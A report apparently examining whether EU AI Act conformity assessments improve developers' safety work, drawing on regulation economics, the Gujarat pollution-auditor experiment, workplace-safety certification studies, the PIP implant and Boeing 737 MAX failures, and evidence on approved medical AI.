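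This account assumes that a company knows where its gaps are and acts as a single decision-maker. *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, by Coglianese and Nash, contrasts this view of firms as rational "black boxes" with regulation that targets their internal management. In practice, a company may not discover a gap until a rule requires someone to look for it.

### Problems nobody was looking for

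Article 9 of the AI Act, on risk management, is an example of what Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation. Such rules require a company to identify hazards, plan how to control them and monitor the results, but let it choose the means. Coglianese and Lazer argue that this approach works for problems where regulators cannot measure results cheaply and companies differ too much for one technical solution to suit them all.

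Their model explains why a company might not look for problems that it would gladly fix. Suppose planning has a 10% chance of revealing a change that saves the company $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so the company won't plan if planning costs $150,000. If the law requires it to plan anyway, the company will make any such change it finds because doing so saves money.

The career-break fault in the CV program is one such problem. Fixing it made the rankings more accurate, which customers want, but the firm might never have paid for the test that revealed it. Other faults need a stronger rule. The table applies Coglianese and Lazer's four cases to the CV program.

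| Does looking pay? | Does fixing pay? | What the law must enforce | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing | The program crashes on scanned CVs, and customers leave |
| No | Yes | Looking | The program misjudges career breaks |
| Yes | No | Fixing | Market research shows that customers like a button that rejects good applicants |
| No | No | Both | The program rejects qualified people over 60, who are not the firm's customers |

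They thought the last case the most common. Article 9 requires both looking and fixing.

If forced discovery works, developers should report problems they had not known about and fix many of them without being ordered to. A Massachusetts law offers some support, because it requires companies that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but not to carry out the plans. In a survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of facilities still reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified.

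A duty to fix whatever planning reveals can have the opposite effect. In a second version of the example, planning also has a 10% chance of revealing a change that benefits only the public, which the regulator would force the company to make at a cost of $2 million. The expected result is now $100,000 − $200,000, a loss of $100,000, so the company prefers not to plan. If it has to plan, it may leave out any hazard that an inspector is unlikely to spot. This is a serious weakness because management-based regulation relies on companies knowing more about their hazards than inspectors do.

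One reply is that regulators can reward disclosure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes "safe harbor" rules, under which a company that finds a violation through systematic auditing, reports it promptly and corrects it can receive a reduced penalty or none. Another reply is that imperfect planning may still do some good. US officials reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000–01 and found significant violations of the hazard-planning rules, mostly incomplete hazard analyses, in 44 of them. Yet Salmonella in meat and poultry was about 10% to 60% lower than before the rules, depending on the product. Coglianese and Lazer caution that these figures do not control for other causes.

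### Safety staff and buyers

A condition on sales may change who wins arguments inside a company. An engineer who wants another month of testing normally has to persuade a sales manager that the delay is worth the lost revenue. If selling without the test is illegal, the manager has to justify breaking the law. If this effect occurs, company records should show releases that safety staff delayed or stopped. The effect will be weak if the company makes a compliance officer with no authority responsible for meeting the condition.

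Buyers are another possible source of pressure, if they can tell good systems from bad. George Akerlof explained what happens when they cannot in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Suppose a good CV-screening program is worth €10,000 a year to an employer and costs €8,000 to supply, while a bad one is worth €4,000 and costs €3,000. If half the programs are good and nobody can tell which, an employer will pay at most the average value, €7,000. That is less than a good program costs to supply, so careful developers leave and only bad programs remain. With a trustworthy mark, a careful developer could charge up to €10,000.

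A condition on market access would make safety work pay for itself, even without inspections. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a market in which companies build products on another developer's AI model and bear some of the costs of safety failures. These companies will therefore pay more for a safer model, and competition between them generally increases the developer's investment in safety.

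The CE mark fits Akerlof's argument only partly. Every high-risk system lawfully on the market will need one, so the mark may exclude the worst systems but cannot help an employer choose among the rest. The effect also depends on what the assessor measures. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) reports an experiment with a simulated AI market in which some low-quality systems are as accurate in external tests as the good ones. A label that reported only accuracy would not expose them. If buyers do drive improvement, we would expect developers to compete on results well above the legal minimum, and employers to ask for those results before they sign.

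### Effort moves to what assessors inspect

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who have several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is a plan to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

In a simple case of the model, a worker divides effort between a measured task (t₁) and an unmeasured one (t₂). The worker's personal cost, C, depends only on the total. If the rewards per unit of effort are a₁ and a₂, the worker maximises

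a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂)

An hour of effort is equally demanding on either task, so a worker who earns more per hour on the measured task spends every hour on it. Rewarding what is easy to measure can therefore be worse than paying a fixed wage.

A safety team may have to choose between work that assessors inspect and work they don't. If assessors read its bias reports but never ask how recruiters use the program, the team has a reason to perfect the reports and stop visiting customers. The results that assessors inspect would then improve, while other results stagnated or got worse.

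Defenders can reply that a company, unlike a teacher, can hire more people, so the new work need not displace the old. Some tasks also support each other, as when the CV firm's bias test led to more accurate rankings. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, so a developer could have one team prepare the assessment and another search for unfamiliar failures. But a separate compliance team can produce a flawless file without changing how the engineers work.

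### What a pass reveals

Even a competent assessor may tell buyers very little. Alessandro Lizzeri showed in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (1999) that, in some markets, a certifier with no competitors profits most by revealing only whether a product meets a minimum standard.

Suppose the products on a market are worth between €0 and €100, with equal numbers at each value, and buyers assume that an uncertified product is worthless. If the certifier passes every product and announces only that it has passed, buyers will pay the average value of €50. Every seller will then pay a fee of up to €50, even one whose product is worth €5. If the certifier publishes exact values instead, its most profitable fee is still €50, but only sellers with products worth more than that will pay, so its income falls by half.

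Under the vague certificate, a seller who raises a product's value from €60 to €90 earns nothing extra, so the theory predicts that developers will do only what they need to pass.

Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, which makes the result less discouraging for AI, where providers that need a notified body can usually choose among several. But a provider with a mediocre system would prefer a certifier that reveals little, so it is doubtful that providers would choose the most informative one.

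Sellers in Lizzeri's model also cannot change the quality of what they sell. In *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, Albano and Lizzeri (2001) let sellers choose quality and found that a certifier gives them more reason to supply good products, though quality stays below the level it would reach if buyers were fully informed.

Legislators can also require developers to report how well a system performs, not just that it passed. *Coarse Grades* contrasts two US labels for household appliances. The voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product meets a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives its energy use and expected cost. The AI Act takes a step toward the second approach by requiring accuracy figures in the instructions for deployers.

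### Procedures without changed work

In the sociological account, organisations seek legitimacy as well as profit. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that many organisations adopt the departments, plans and procedures that society expects, then keep these separate from the daily work, which they called decoupling. Managers of such organisations avoid inspections or make them ceremonial, because close inspection would expose the gap. In the paper's example, hospitals treat patients but try to ignore information on cure rates.

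Decoupling is easier where outsiders cannot judge the product. Meyer and Rowan pointed out that customers and governments can inspect a car and discredit it, but that a high school graduate is much harder to discredit. A program that ranks job applicants is also hard to judge, because nobody sees how the rejected applicants would have done the job.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how US employers responded to civil rights law. According to the podcast Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* (2024), she found that organisations have to work out for themselves what compliance means when a law is ambiguous, regulates procedures and has weak enforcement. Many employers set up grievance procedures to protect themselves from liability, whether or not these reduced discrimination, and courts could come to accept the procedures as evidence of compliance. Much of the AI Act meets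 Edelman's conditions, because it requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable", many of its duties concern procedures, and a provider that uses internal control may never be inspected.

The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often cannot examine complex work directly, so they examine the organisation's own system of controls. He argued that an audit can then become a ritual that reassures the public without revealing much about the work.

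These theories predict that developers with very different risks will adopt similar documents and job titles, and that the number of harmful errors will barely change. Defenders have several answers. Meyer and Rowan did not regard ceremonial compliance as fraud, and thought that people who publicly commit to a procedure often work harder behind the scenes to make things run. Courts sometimes hold an employer liable even when it has a procedure in place. A notified body can test an AI system as well as read its documentation. And where nobody can measure the result or prescribe a technical solution, other kinds of rule may do no better.

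### Results just above the pass mark

Developers who aim only to pass should produce results that bunch just above the minimum. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an AI vendor that chooses how open its system is to auditing and how much work it does to prevent harm. Customers demand a minimum level of openness, and the vendor provides exactly that much, because more would cost money and make penalties more likely. How much harm it prevents depends on the enforcement it expects.

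In one worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing. The vendor reduces it to 37% when customers find it hard to switch and there are no independent audits, to 27% when switching is easier, and to zero when there are also strong independent audits. The numbers are hypothetical, but they illustrate how a vendor can meet the visible requirement in every case while doing very different amounts of safety work.

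Bunching can also come from repeated testing. A developer that accepts any measured impact ratio of 0.80 or more might test a program whose true ratio is 0.78. If results typically vary by 0.025 from sample to sample, the program has about a 21% chance of passing one test, but about a 70% chance of passing at least one of five. The developer would break the Act's documentation rules by leaving out the failures, but an outsider might not notice. Auditors who depend on their clients can produce a similar pattern, as in the Indian state of Gujarat, where they reported many pollution readings just below the legal limit.

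A checklist with several pass marks creates another loophole, which Singh and colleagues analyse. Suppose a program must judge at least 80% of men and 80% of women correctly. One program scores 95% for men and 75% for women, and another scores the reverse, so both fail. A provider that sends each applicant to one of the two at random scores 85% for both groups and passes, although it has improved neither program. Regulators can treat such mixtures as failures, but Singh and colleagues show that doing so would also exclude some providers that comply.

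Defenders can point out that a cluster of scores above the pass mark may reflect real improvement. A program whose score rises from 0.70 to 0.81 treats women better than before, even if its developer stops there. A regulator who wants more can raise the mark. An independent test on new data would show whether the improvement is real.

### Observations that would show a real effect

The following would suggest that an assessment requirement had changed developers' work as well as their documents:

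- Systems do better on tests that the developer has not seen in advance.
- Technical files include failed tests and the changes that followed.
- Safety staff delay, redesign or cancel some releases, at a cost in sales.
- Work that assessors do not inspect stays as good as before or improves.
- Independent retests confirm results that lie just above a pass mark.
- Practices improve more where detection is likelier, for example where authorities inspect often or a notified body takes part.
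- People suffer less harm than they do from similar systems that are exempt, such as versions already on sale when the rules begin to apply.

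## Have certificates and outside auditors made other industries safer?

Outside auditors can reduce harm, but the best evidence comes from an experiment in which companies neither chose nor paid their auditors. Studies of companies with safety certificates have reached different conclusions about whether certification prevents injuries or mostly attracts companies that were already safe. Nearly all of this research concerns pollution and workplace accidents, which are easier to count than most of the harms the AI Act addresses.

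### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, ordered heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured the plant's pollution and reported to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

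The old system had formal safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors were often skipping measurements.

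The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked about half of them at random for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, on unannounced visits usually within a couple of weeks.
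4. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements most closely earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, which would draw less attention than reporting very clean air.

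| Result | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants that falsely showed compliance | 29% | About 5% |
| Particulate readings that auditors put at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still reported suspiciously many results just under the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the plants in the new system, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest firms.

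Plants under the new system also polluted less. The researchers measured emissions at both groups of plants about six months after the last audits, and average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The change in air pollution was small and could have been due to chance.

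The dirtiest plants made almost all of the cuts in pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could have been chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's penalties. Honest audits made detection more likely for every polluter, but only the worst were likely to face heavy penalties. Plants with readings more than ten times the limit received a closure warning or lost their power supply in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% for readings less than 1.5 times the limit.

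The size of the effect depends partly on a few plants in the old system with extremely high readings. Capping the most extreme 0.5% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.14 standard deviations, and capping the top 1% reduces it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping because those plants had records of violations and their other samples were also far above average. Even the lowest estimate is still statistically significant, though only barely.

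A tentative calculation put the cost of the new system at $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300. The calculation relied on strong assumptions about the damage that pollution causes and on incomplete figures for the cost of cleaning up.

The experiment compared two kinds of audit, so it cannot show how much plants would have polluted without any audits. It also lasted only two years, and over a longer period auditors might have learned to collude with the people who checked their work.

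Many plants also avoided the audits. Roughly 30% of plants in each group filed no report in a given year, and the results suggest that, under the old system, the especially dirty plants were among them. Some had decided that the rules did not apply to them. An AI developer can similarly avoid an audit by concluding that its product is not high-risk, and better auditors would not help in that case.

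### Which parts do notified bodies have?

Every plant in the new system got all four parts, and the sample was too small to test each one separately. The parts also depend on one another. If auditors were paid more but no one checked their results, they could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. If plants still chose their auditors, repeat measurements would discourage false readings, but a reputation for leniency would still bring auditors business.

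There is some evidence about the effects of individual parts of the new system. Reported pollution at plants in that system rose by 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began to receive bonuses for accuracy, which suggests that the bonuses made them more truthful. But every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so this estimate holds only if nothing else changed then. Audit firms also reported more accurately at plants in the old system if the colleges had recently rechecked one of their clients there, perhaps because the firms realised that those reports could be checked too.

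Most notified bodies under the AI Act will work under conditions closer to Gujarat's old system.

| Part of the Gujarat reform | Notified bodies under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | The provider normally chooses |
| Flat fee from a central pool | The provider pays the body it has chosen |
| Independent repeat measurements of 20% of readings | Authorities monitor the bodies, but the Act does not require them to repeat a set share of assessments |
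| Pay for accuracy | None |

The main exception is biometric systems for police, immigration and asylum authorities, which a market surveillance authority assesses. The Act also requires notified bodies to be independent of the providers they assess and bars them from consulting for those providers. These rules remove some conflicts of interest, but not the conflict over fees.

Notified bodies may still be more reliable than Gujarat's auditors. A large testing company has a reputation in many industries to protect, and losing its designation would cost far more than one client's fee. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in concentrated markets have better incentives, but point out that even in very concentrated US markets, reporting did not stay reliable without oversight. A shortage of notified bodies could make leniency less likely for a while, since an assessor with a long waiting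 list has little reason to fear losing a client.

Repeat checks would be easier for AI in one respect, because a second assessor could run the same version of a program on the same test data months later, whereas wastewater changes from day to day. Deciding whether the first assessor had made a mistake would be harder, because the AI Act has no numerical limits like Gujarat's.

### From the experiment to national rules

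Gujarat adopted much of the new system. According to 3ie, which supported the study and so has an interest in its influence, the state's revised scheme of January 2015 included random assignment, set fees and rechecks by academic auditors.

India's national rules (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025) also require random assignment of auditors. They bar auditors from having a financial interest in a company they audit and from auditing their own earlier work. But they leave the amount and method of payment to later guidelines. They also let companies commission audits themselves, without explaining how this fits with random assignment.

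Enforcement may be a bigger problem. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reported that 5,671 of the 11,562 approved posts at state pollution boards were vacant. Ashok Kumar Ghosh, a former chairman of one board, told the outlet that authorities would still have to act on the violations auditors found. The dirtiest plants in the experiment cut their pollution under a regulator that regularly disconnected polluters' electricity. More honest assessments might change little in an EU country whose market surveillance authority rarely acted on bad results.

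### What makes auditors report more problems?

Clothing and electronics brands often send auditors to their suppliers' factories to look for dangerous conditions, child labour and excessive overtime. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 such audits in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016). Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit, when an auditor had visited the factory before, and when the team had less experience or training. All-male teams also reported fewer violations than mixed or all-female ones.

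Nobody assigned these auditors at random, so the differences could partly reflect which factories got which team. More reported violations also do not prove that conditions later improved. Still, the result on payment agrees with the Gujarat experiment, and the other results suggest changes that a notified body could make without a new law, such as rotating the staff who assess a developer and training them to test models as well as read documents. Rotation alone is unlikely to be enough, since Gujarat's old system already limited each audit firm to three years with a plant.

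### Do safety certificates prevent injuries?

OHSAS 18001 was a voluntary standard for managing health and safety at work, and the basis for ISO 45001, which replaced it. It required companies to have procedures for matters such as finding hazards, but did not set a maximum number of injuries. This makes it a fairly close counterpart to the quality management system requirements in Article 17 of the AI Act, although outside certifiers checked companies' systems under OHSAS 18001 and most providers of high-risk AI will check their own quality management systems.

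Companies that already take safety seriously can get certified more easily, so lower injury rates at certified workplaces do not by themselves show that certification works. Researchers therefore often match certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compare how their injury rates change. Suppose a certified factory goes from 10 injuries a year to 7, while a similar uncertified factory goes from 10 to 9. Injuries fell by three at the first and one at the second, so the estimated effect of certification is two fewer injuries a year. This assumes that both factories would otherwise have followed the same trend. If the certified factory had also just hired a better safety manager, the estimate might include the manager's effect.

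*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) applied this approach to US workplaces from 1995 to 2016. LRQA, which sells certification, reports in *The Future in Focus* that the researchers obtained records of just over 1,300 certifications from ten certification bodies. They linked these to injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, so they did not have to rely on companies' answers about whether certification had helped.

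Safer workplaces were more likely to become certified. After accounting for this, Viswanathan and colleagues estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%. Cases serious enough for the worker to change jobs or have restricted duties fell by 24%.

A Danish study, *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024), found no such improvement. It compared 805 workplaces that adopted a certified safety system with 12,297 similar workplaces that did not. The adopters' risk of severe accidents was already 14% lower two years before certification, and it was 15% lower three years after. The adopters did not have fewer reportable accidents overall.

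The Danish result does not rule out an effect. A company that wants a certificate may start making changes years before it passes, and Dyreborg and colleagues accept this as one explanation for the early gap. In that case, the prospect of assessment improved safety before the study's first measurement. The other explanation is that the companies that applied were already safer, and the accident figures alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

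Differences in public inspection might also matter. *Interaction between OHS regulation and OHS certification in Denmark*, by Hendriksen, Jørgensen and Jørgensen, describes a 2001 law that exempted certified companies from an initial government inspection. In practice, private certifiers took over that inspection unless someone reported a problem such as a work accident. If government inspectors continued to visit uncertified workplaces, the Danish study may have partly compared private certification with public inspection. Finding no difference would then be weaker evidence against certification.

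Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* also provides experimental evidence on public inspections. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, chose workplaces for inspection at random. Being chosen reduced injuries that kept people off work by an estimated 3% over the inspection year and the following three years. Only about 80% of the chosen workplaces were inspected, so an actual inspection reduced these injuries by an estimated 4%, or 0.8 injuries. The results fell just short of statistical significance.

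These figures make the 20% estimate for certification look rather high. Certification may well prevent more injuries than a single inspection, because the company has to change its procedures and keep passing audits. But we would also expect a gap this large if the matching had missed some of the difference between companies that wanted a certificate and those that did not. The two studies measured different kinds of injury, so their results are only roughly comparable.

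*OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) also found that 211 certified manufacturers listed on US stock exchanges had better safety, sales growth, productivity and profitability than expected without certification. The gains were larger in companies with more complex operations and in companies where a problem at one stage quickly affects the next. That is mildly encouraging for AI developers, whose products often combine several models and data sources, but listed manufacturers differ from software start-ups in many other ways.

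It is also unclear which part of a safety management system helps. Australia's transport safety investigator, the ATSB, reviewed 19 studies that used objective measures such as accidents. Several found significantly fewer accidents in organisations with certified systems, but the studies did not agree on which components mattered most. Research based on what staff reported commonly pointed to management commitment and communication about safety. Assessors can check for a signed safety policy much more easily than they can judge whether a manager would be willing to delay a release.

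### Certificates for quality and pollution

ISO 9001 is a general standard for quality management, so any effect on safety would be a by-product. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, examined a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. Companies that adopted the standard were much less likely to go out of business than similar ones that did not. Their injury rates declined slightly, but their total injury costs did not. The difference in survival may be a reason for caution about these results, because it suggests that better-run companies chose the standard. A quality management system for AI that focused on delivery times and customer complaints could similarly do little for people whom the AI wrongly rejects.

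ISO 14001 applies the same approach to environmental management. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied over 3,000 US facilities with major air emissions and found that certified facilities cut their pollution more than uncertified ones. They accounted for each facility's past emissions and legal compliance record, and used a further statistical model to estimate which facilities were likely to get certified. Such a model needs a factor that influences whether a facility gets certified but does not otherwise affect its pollution. That factor is hard to find, since pressure from customers or neighbours can easily affect both.

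The "weak swords" in the title refer to the standard's limited means of monitoring and punishing members. The result suggests that a certificate can be useful even when enforcement is weak. However, these companies volunteered, and a developer that seeks approval only because the law requires it may put in less effort.

### When the law requires a plan

Compulsory rules apply to reluctant companies as well as willing ones. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear studied the pollution-planning laws of fourteen US states, including the Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals. Most of these laws, including the Massachusetts one, required plants to have a plan but not to carry it out.

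Bennear used data on about 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare changes in states with and without these planning laws. Plants that had to plan cut toxic chemical releases more and were more likely to change production to create less waste. The reduction was roughly 30%, but it faded after about six years, possibly because plants found the cheap improvements first and had fewer left later.

The law applied to all plants above certain thresholds, so the result does not depend on the best plants volunteering. But states chose whether to pass such a law, and those that did may also have pressured polluters in other ways.

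The data had a second weakness. Plants reported their own releases and could stop once their chemical use fell below a threshold, even if they were still releasing almost as much as before. In *What Do We Really Know?* (2008), Bennear estimated that plants that stopped reporting could account for up to 40% of the apparent fall in reported releases in Massachusetts.

Of these studies, Bennear's comes closest to the situation of a company that must assess its own AI system. It supports the idea that requiring companies to look for problems can lead them to fix some, even without outside approval. It also suggests that authorities should check whether the effect lasts and whether companies are avoiding the rules by describing their products differently.

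### Counting the harm

Inspectors can test water for pollution, and injured workers usually know they are injured, but a job applicant whom an AI system wrongly rejects may never learn of the mistake. To tell whether hiring became fairer after December 2027, researchers would need employers' records of applicants' qualifications and hiring outcomes from before and after the rules applied.

The AI harms most like workplace injuries are frequent, recognisable errors, such as a medical program missing tumours. A rare failure that affects thousands of people at once is a different problem. Even 805 certified workplaces would provide little information about an accident that happens once a decade, and reducing everyday errors does not necessarily make such an accident less likely. Investigators often have to learn about rare failures from individual cases.

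A case can show how a dangerous product passed an assessment and whether the rules allowed the assessor to miss the danger, but not how often assessments fail or how many accidents they prevent. Investigators and courts wrote thousands of pages about the two failures below, but nobody writes a report when an assessor keeps a faulty implant off the market.

### PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel in its approved design. EU law required a notified body to assess the company, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing organisation. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between November 1998 and November 2008. It announced every visit in advance, and PIP hid the industrial silicone. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had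 reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants. A French court convicted the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland. She argued that if it had checked PIP's invoices and delivery notes, it would have found that PIP was not using the approved gel. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but that they had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court left national law to determine when a notified body is liable to patients.

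Schmitt lost her case in Germany later that year. But in 2020 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that patients can in principle claim damages from a notified body that fails in its duties, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, had been negligent. The risk of paying damages gives an assessor a financial reason to be strict, which partly offsets its interest in keeping the client. The threat is weaker, though, if victims must litigate for a decade to establish that they can sue.

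The fraud also led to tougher rules for medical devices. The EU's 2017 regulation requires notified bodies to visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years. Annex VII of the AI Act requires periodic audits but does not require them to be unannounced.

An AI developer could do what PIP did by having one model assessed and selling another. This should be easier to detect than industrial silicone, because an assessor can compare the digital fingerprint of the approved model file with that of the file on the developer's servers. But someone has to make that comparison after the certificate is issued, preferably without warning the developer.

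### The Boeing 737 MAX

PIP deceived an outside assessor, but at Boeing much of the assessment took place inside the company. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had long let aircraft manufacturers' employees carry out some certification work on its behalf. From 2009, Boeing ran an internal organisation to do this work. Its members were Boeing employees but represented the FAA when they checked the company's designs.

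The 737 MAX had software, called MCAS, that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. In the version that entered service, a false reading from a single sensor could activate it repeatedly. This contributed to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people. During development, Boeing had made MCAS considerably more powerful and extended it to low-speed flight, but key FAA officials did not know the full extent of these changes.

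The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, concluded in 2019 that the FAA had not understood MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software, well enough to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work was adequate. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the responding employees who represented the FAA said they had felt undue pressure, according to a 2020 report by the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

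Delegation does not always make products more dangerous. Commercial flying became much safer over decades in which the FAA delegated a great deal of work, and manufacturers' engineers often know a design better than any official. But the crashes show that technical knowledge is not enough if the people doing the checks answer to managers with a delivery deadline and the regulator does not learn about important changes.

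Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that gave the FAA a role in approving the company employees who act on its behalf and made it illegal for their supervisors to interfere with their work. Under the AI Act's internal control procedure, an engineer who checks a hiring program has no comparable approval from a regulator or protection from interference.

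## What has market approval done for the safety of medical AI?

Medical software is the only large class of AI products that has needed approval for years. By March 2023, European hospitals could choose among at least 173 approved AI programs for reading scans. Most medical AI goes through a notified body or a public agency, so evidence from it applies best to AI in regulated products and less well to the hiring programs whose makers will assess their own products.

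Developers now publish far more evidence about approved products than they did in 2020. Manufacturers have also recalled devices without a public clinical study more often than devices with one. But approval rules are only one possible explanation for either pattern.

### The EU and US routes

EU law sorts medical devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Manufacturers certify most class I devices themselves, but a notified body must certify devices in the higher classes. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 (MDR) replaced an older directive in May 2021 and requires more clinical evidence, more detailed documentation and closer monitoring after sale. A companion regulation covers diagnostic tests.

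Under the old directive, many developers of medical AI assessed their own products. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021) found that 32 of 100 CE-marked programs were in class I, which allowed self-certification, and 53 were in class IIa. They could not establish the class of the rest. Similar products were sometimes in different classes, so one company could certify its own program for finding blocked brain arteries while a competitor needed an outside audit. The MDR was expected to end most self-certification by moving AI for medical imaging into class IIa or IIb.

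In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a public agency, decides whether a device may go on sale. It has three main routes:

- **510(k) clearance:** The company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. It does not have to run a new trial on patients.
- **De Novo:** The company has a new kind of device with no suitable predecessor, so it must show independently that the device is safe and effective.
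- **Premarket approval:** The company must supply the most evidence, because this route is for the riskiest devices. Even here, according to *From Registry to Reality*, only a minority of manufacturers have to run randomised, blinded trials.

Nearly all AI devices take the first route. Of the 100 programs that van Leeuwen and colleagues studied, 51 could also be sold in the US, and 48 of those had 510(k) clearance. This route lets a new program rely on its similarity to an older one that was cleared the same way, so a chain of devices may rest on little clinical testing.

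### More published evidence, mostly about accuracy

The clinical evidence that companies give notified bodies is not public, so researchers have counted published studies instead. van Leeuwen and colleagues found no peer-reviewed evidence for 64 of the 100 programs. They sorted the 237 papers on the other 36 using a scale with six levels. For a program that finds lung nodules, the levels would ask:

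1. Does the program work technically, for example by measuring the same nodule consistently?
2. How accurately does it find nodules on its own?
3. Do radiologists make better diagnoses with it?
4. Does it change how doctors treat patients?
5. Do patients live longer or better?
6. Are the benefits worth the cost?

Most papers provided evidence no higher than level 2, and only 18 products had evidence at level 3 or above. About four-fifths of the papers were retrospective, which usually means researchers ran a program on scans hospitals had already collected.

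In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) repeated the earlier review with the 173 products on the market in March 2023. They also followed 85 products that appeared in both reviews.

| Highest level of published evidence | All products, 2020 | All products, 2023 | Same 85 products, 2020 | Same 85 products, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 34% | 61% | 19% |
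| Technical performance or accuracy (levels 1–2) | 18% | 35% | 19% | 39% |
| Effects on diagnosis, treatment, patients or costs (levels 3–6) | 18% | 31% | 20% | 43% |

The number of studies grew faster than their quality. About 24% of the newer papers examined effects at level 3 or above, compared with 22% of the earlier ones. The share using data from several hospitals rose from 30% to 41%. The share done without vendor involvement fell from 49% to 45%, and the share that followed patients forward in time fell from 19% to 16%, though both declines could be due to chance.

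These figures are only a rough guide to how developers work. A company may test its program thoroughly but show the results only to its notified body. Another company may publish more because hospitals ask for papers before they buy, without testing more.

### What buyers can find out

Hospitals often have little information about how an approved program was built. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024) examined the public documentation for 14 radiology products in class IIb, which requires assessment by a notified body. The researchers scored each product on 55 questions about its development, validation, ethical safeguards and limits, giving full or partial credit for the answers they found. The median score was 29%, and scores ranged from 6% to 61%. Information about training data was one of the major gaps.

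A hospital with many elderly patients may therefore be unable to tell whether a chest X-ray program learned mostly from younger people. Developers may still have done the work and given that information to the notified body, but the low scores show that outside approval has not led companies to tell buyers much. Article 13 of the AI Act, which covers instructions for deployers, could close part of this gap.

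### Did the MDR cause the increase?

Published evidence grew while the EU was tightening its rules, as we would expect if the MDR had worked. But the timing fits only loosely. Legislators extended the transitional periods for older devices several times, so many products on sale in 2023 had probably not yet passed an assessment under the new rules.

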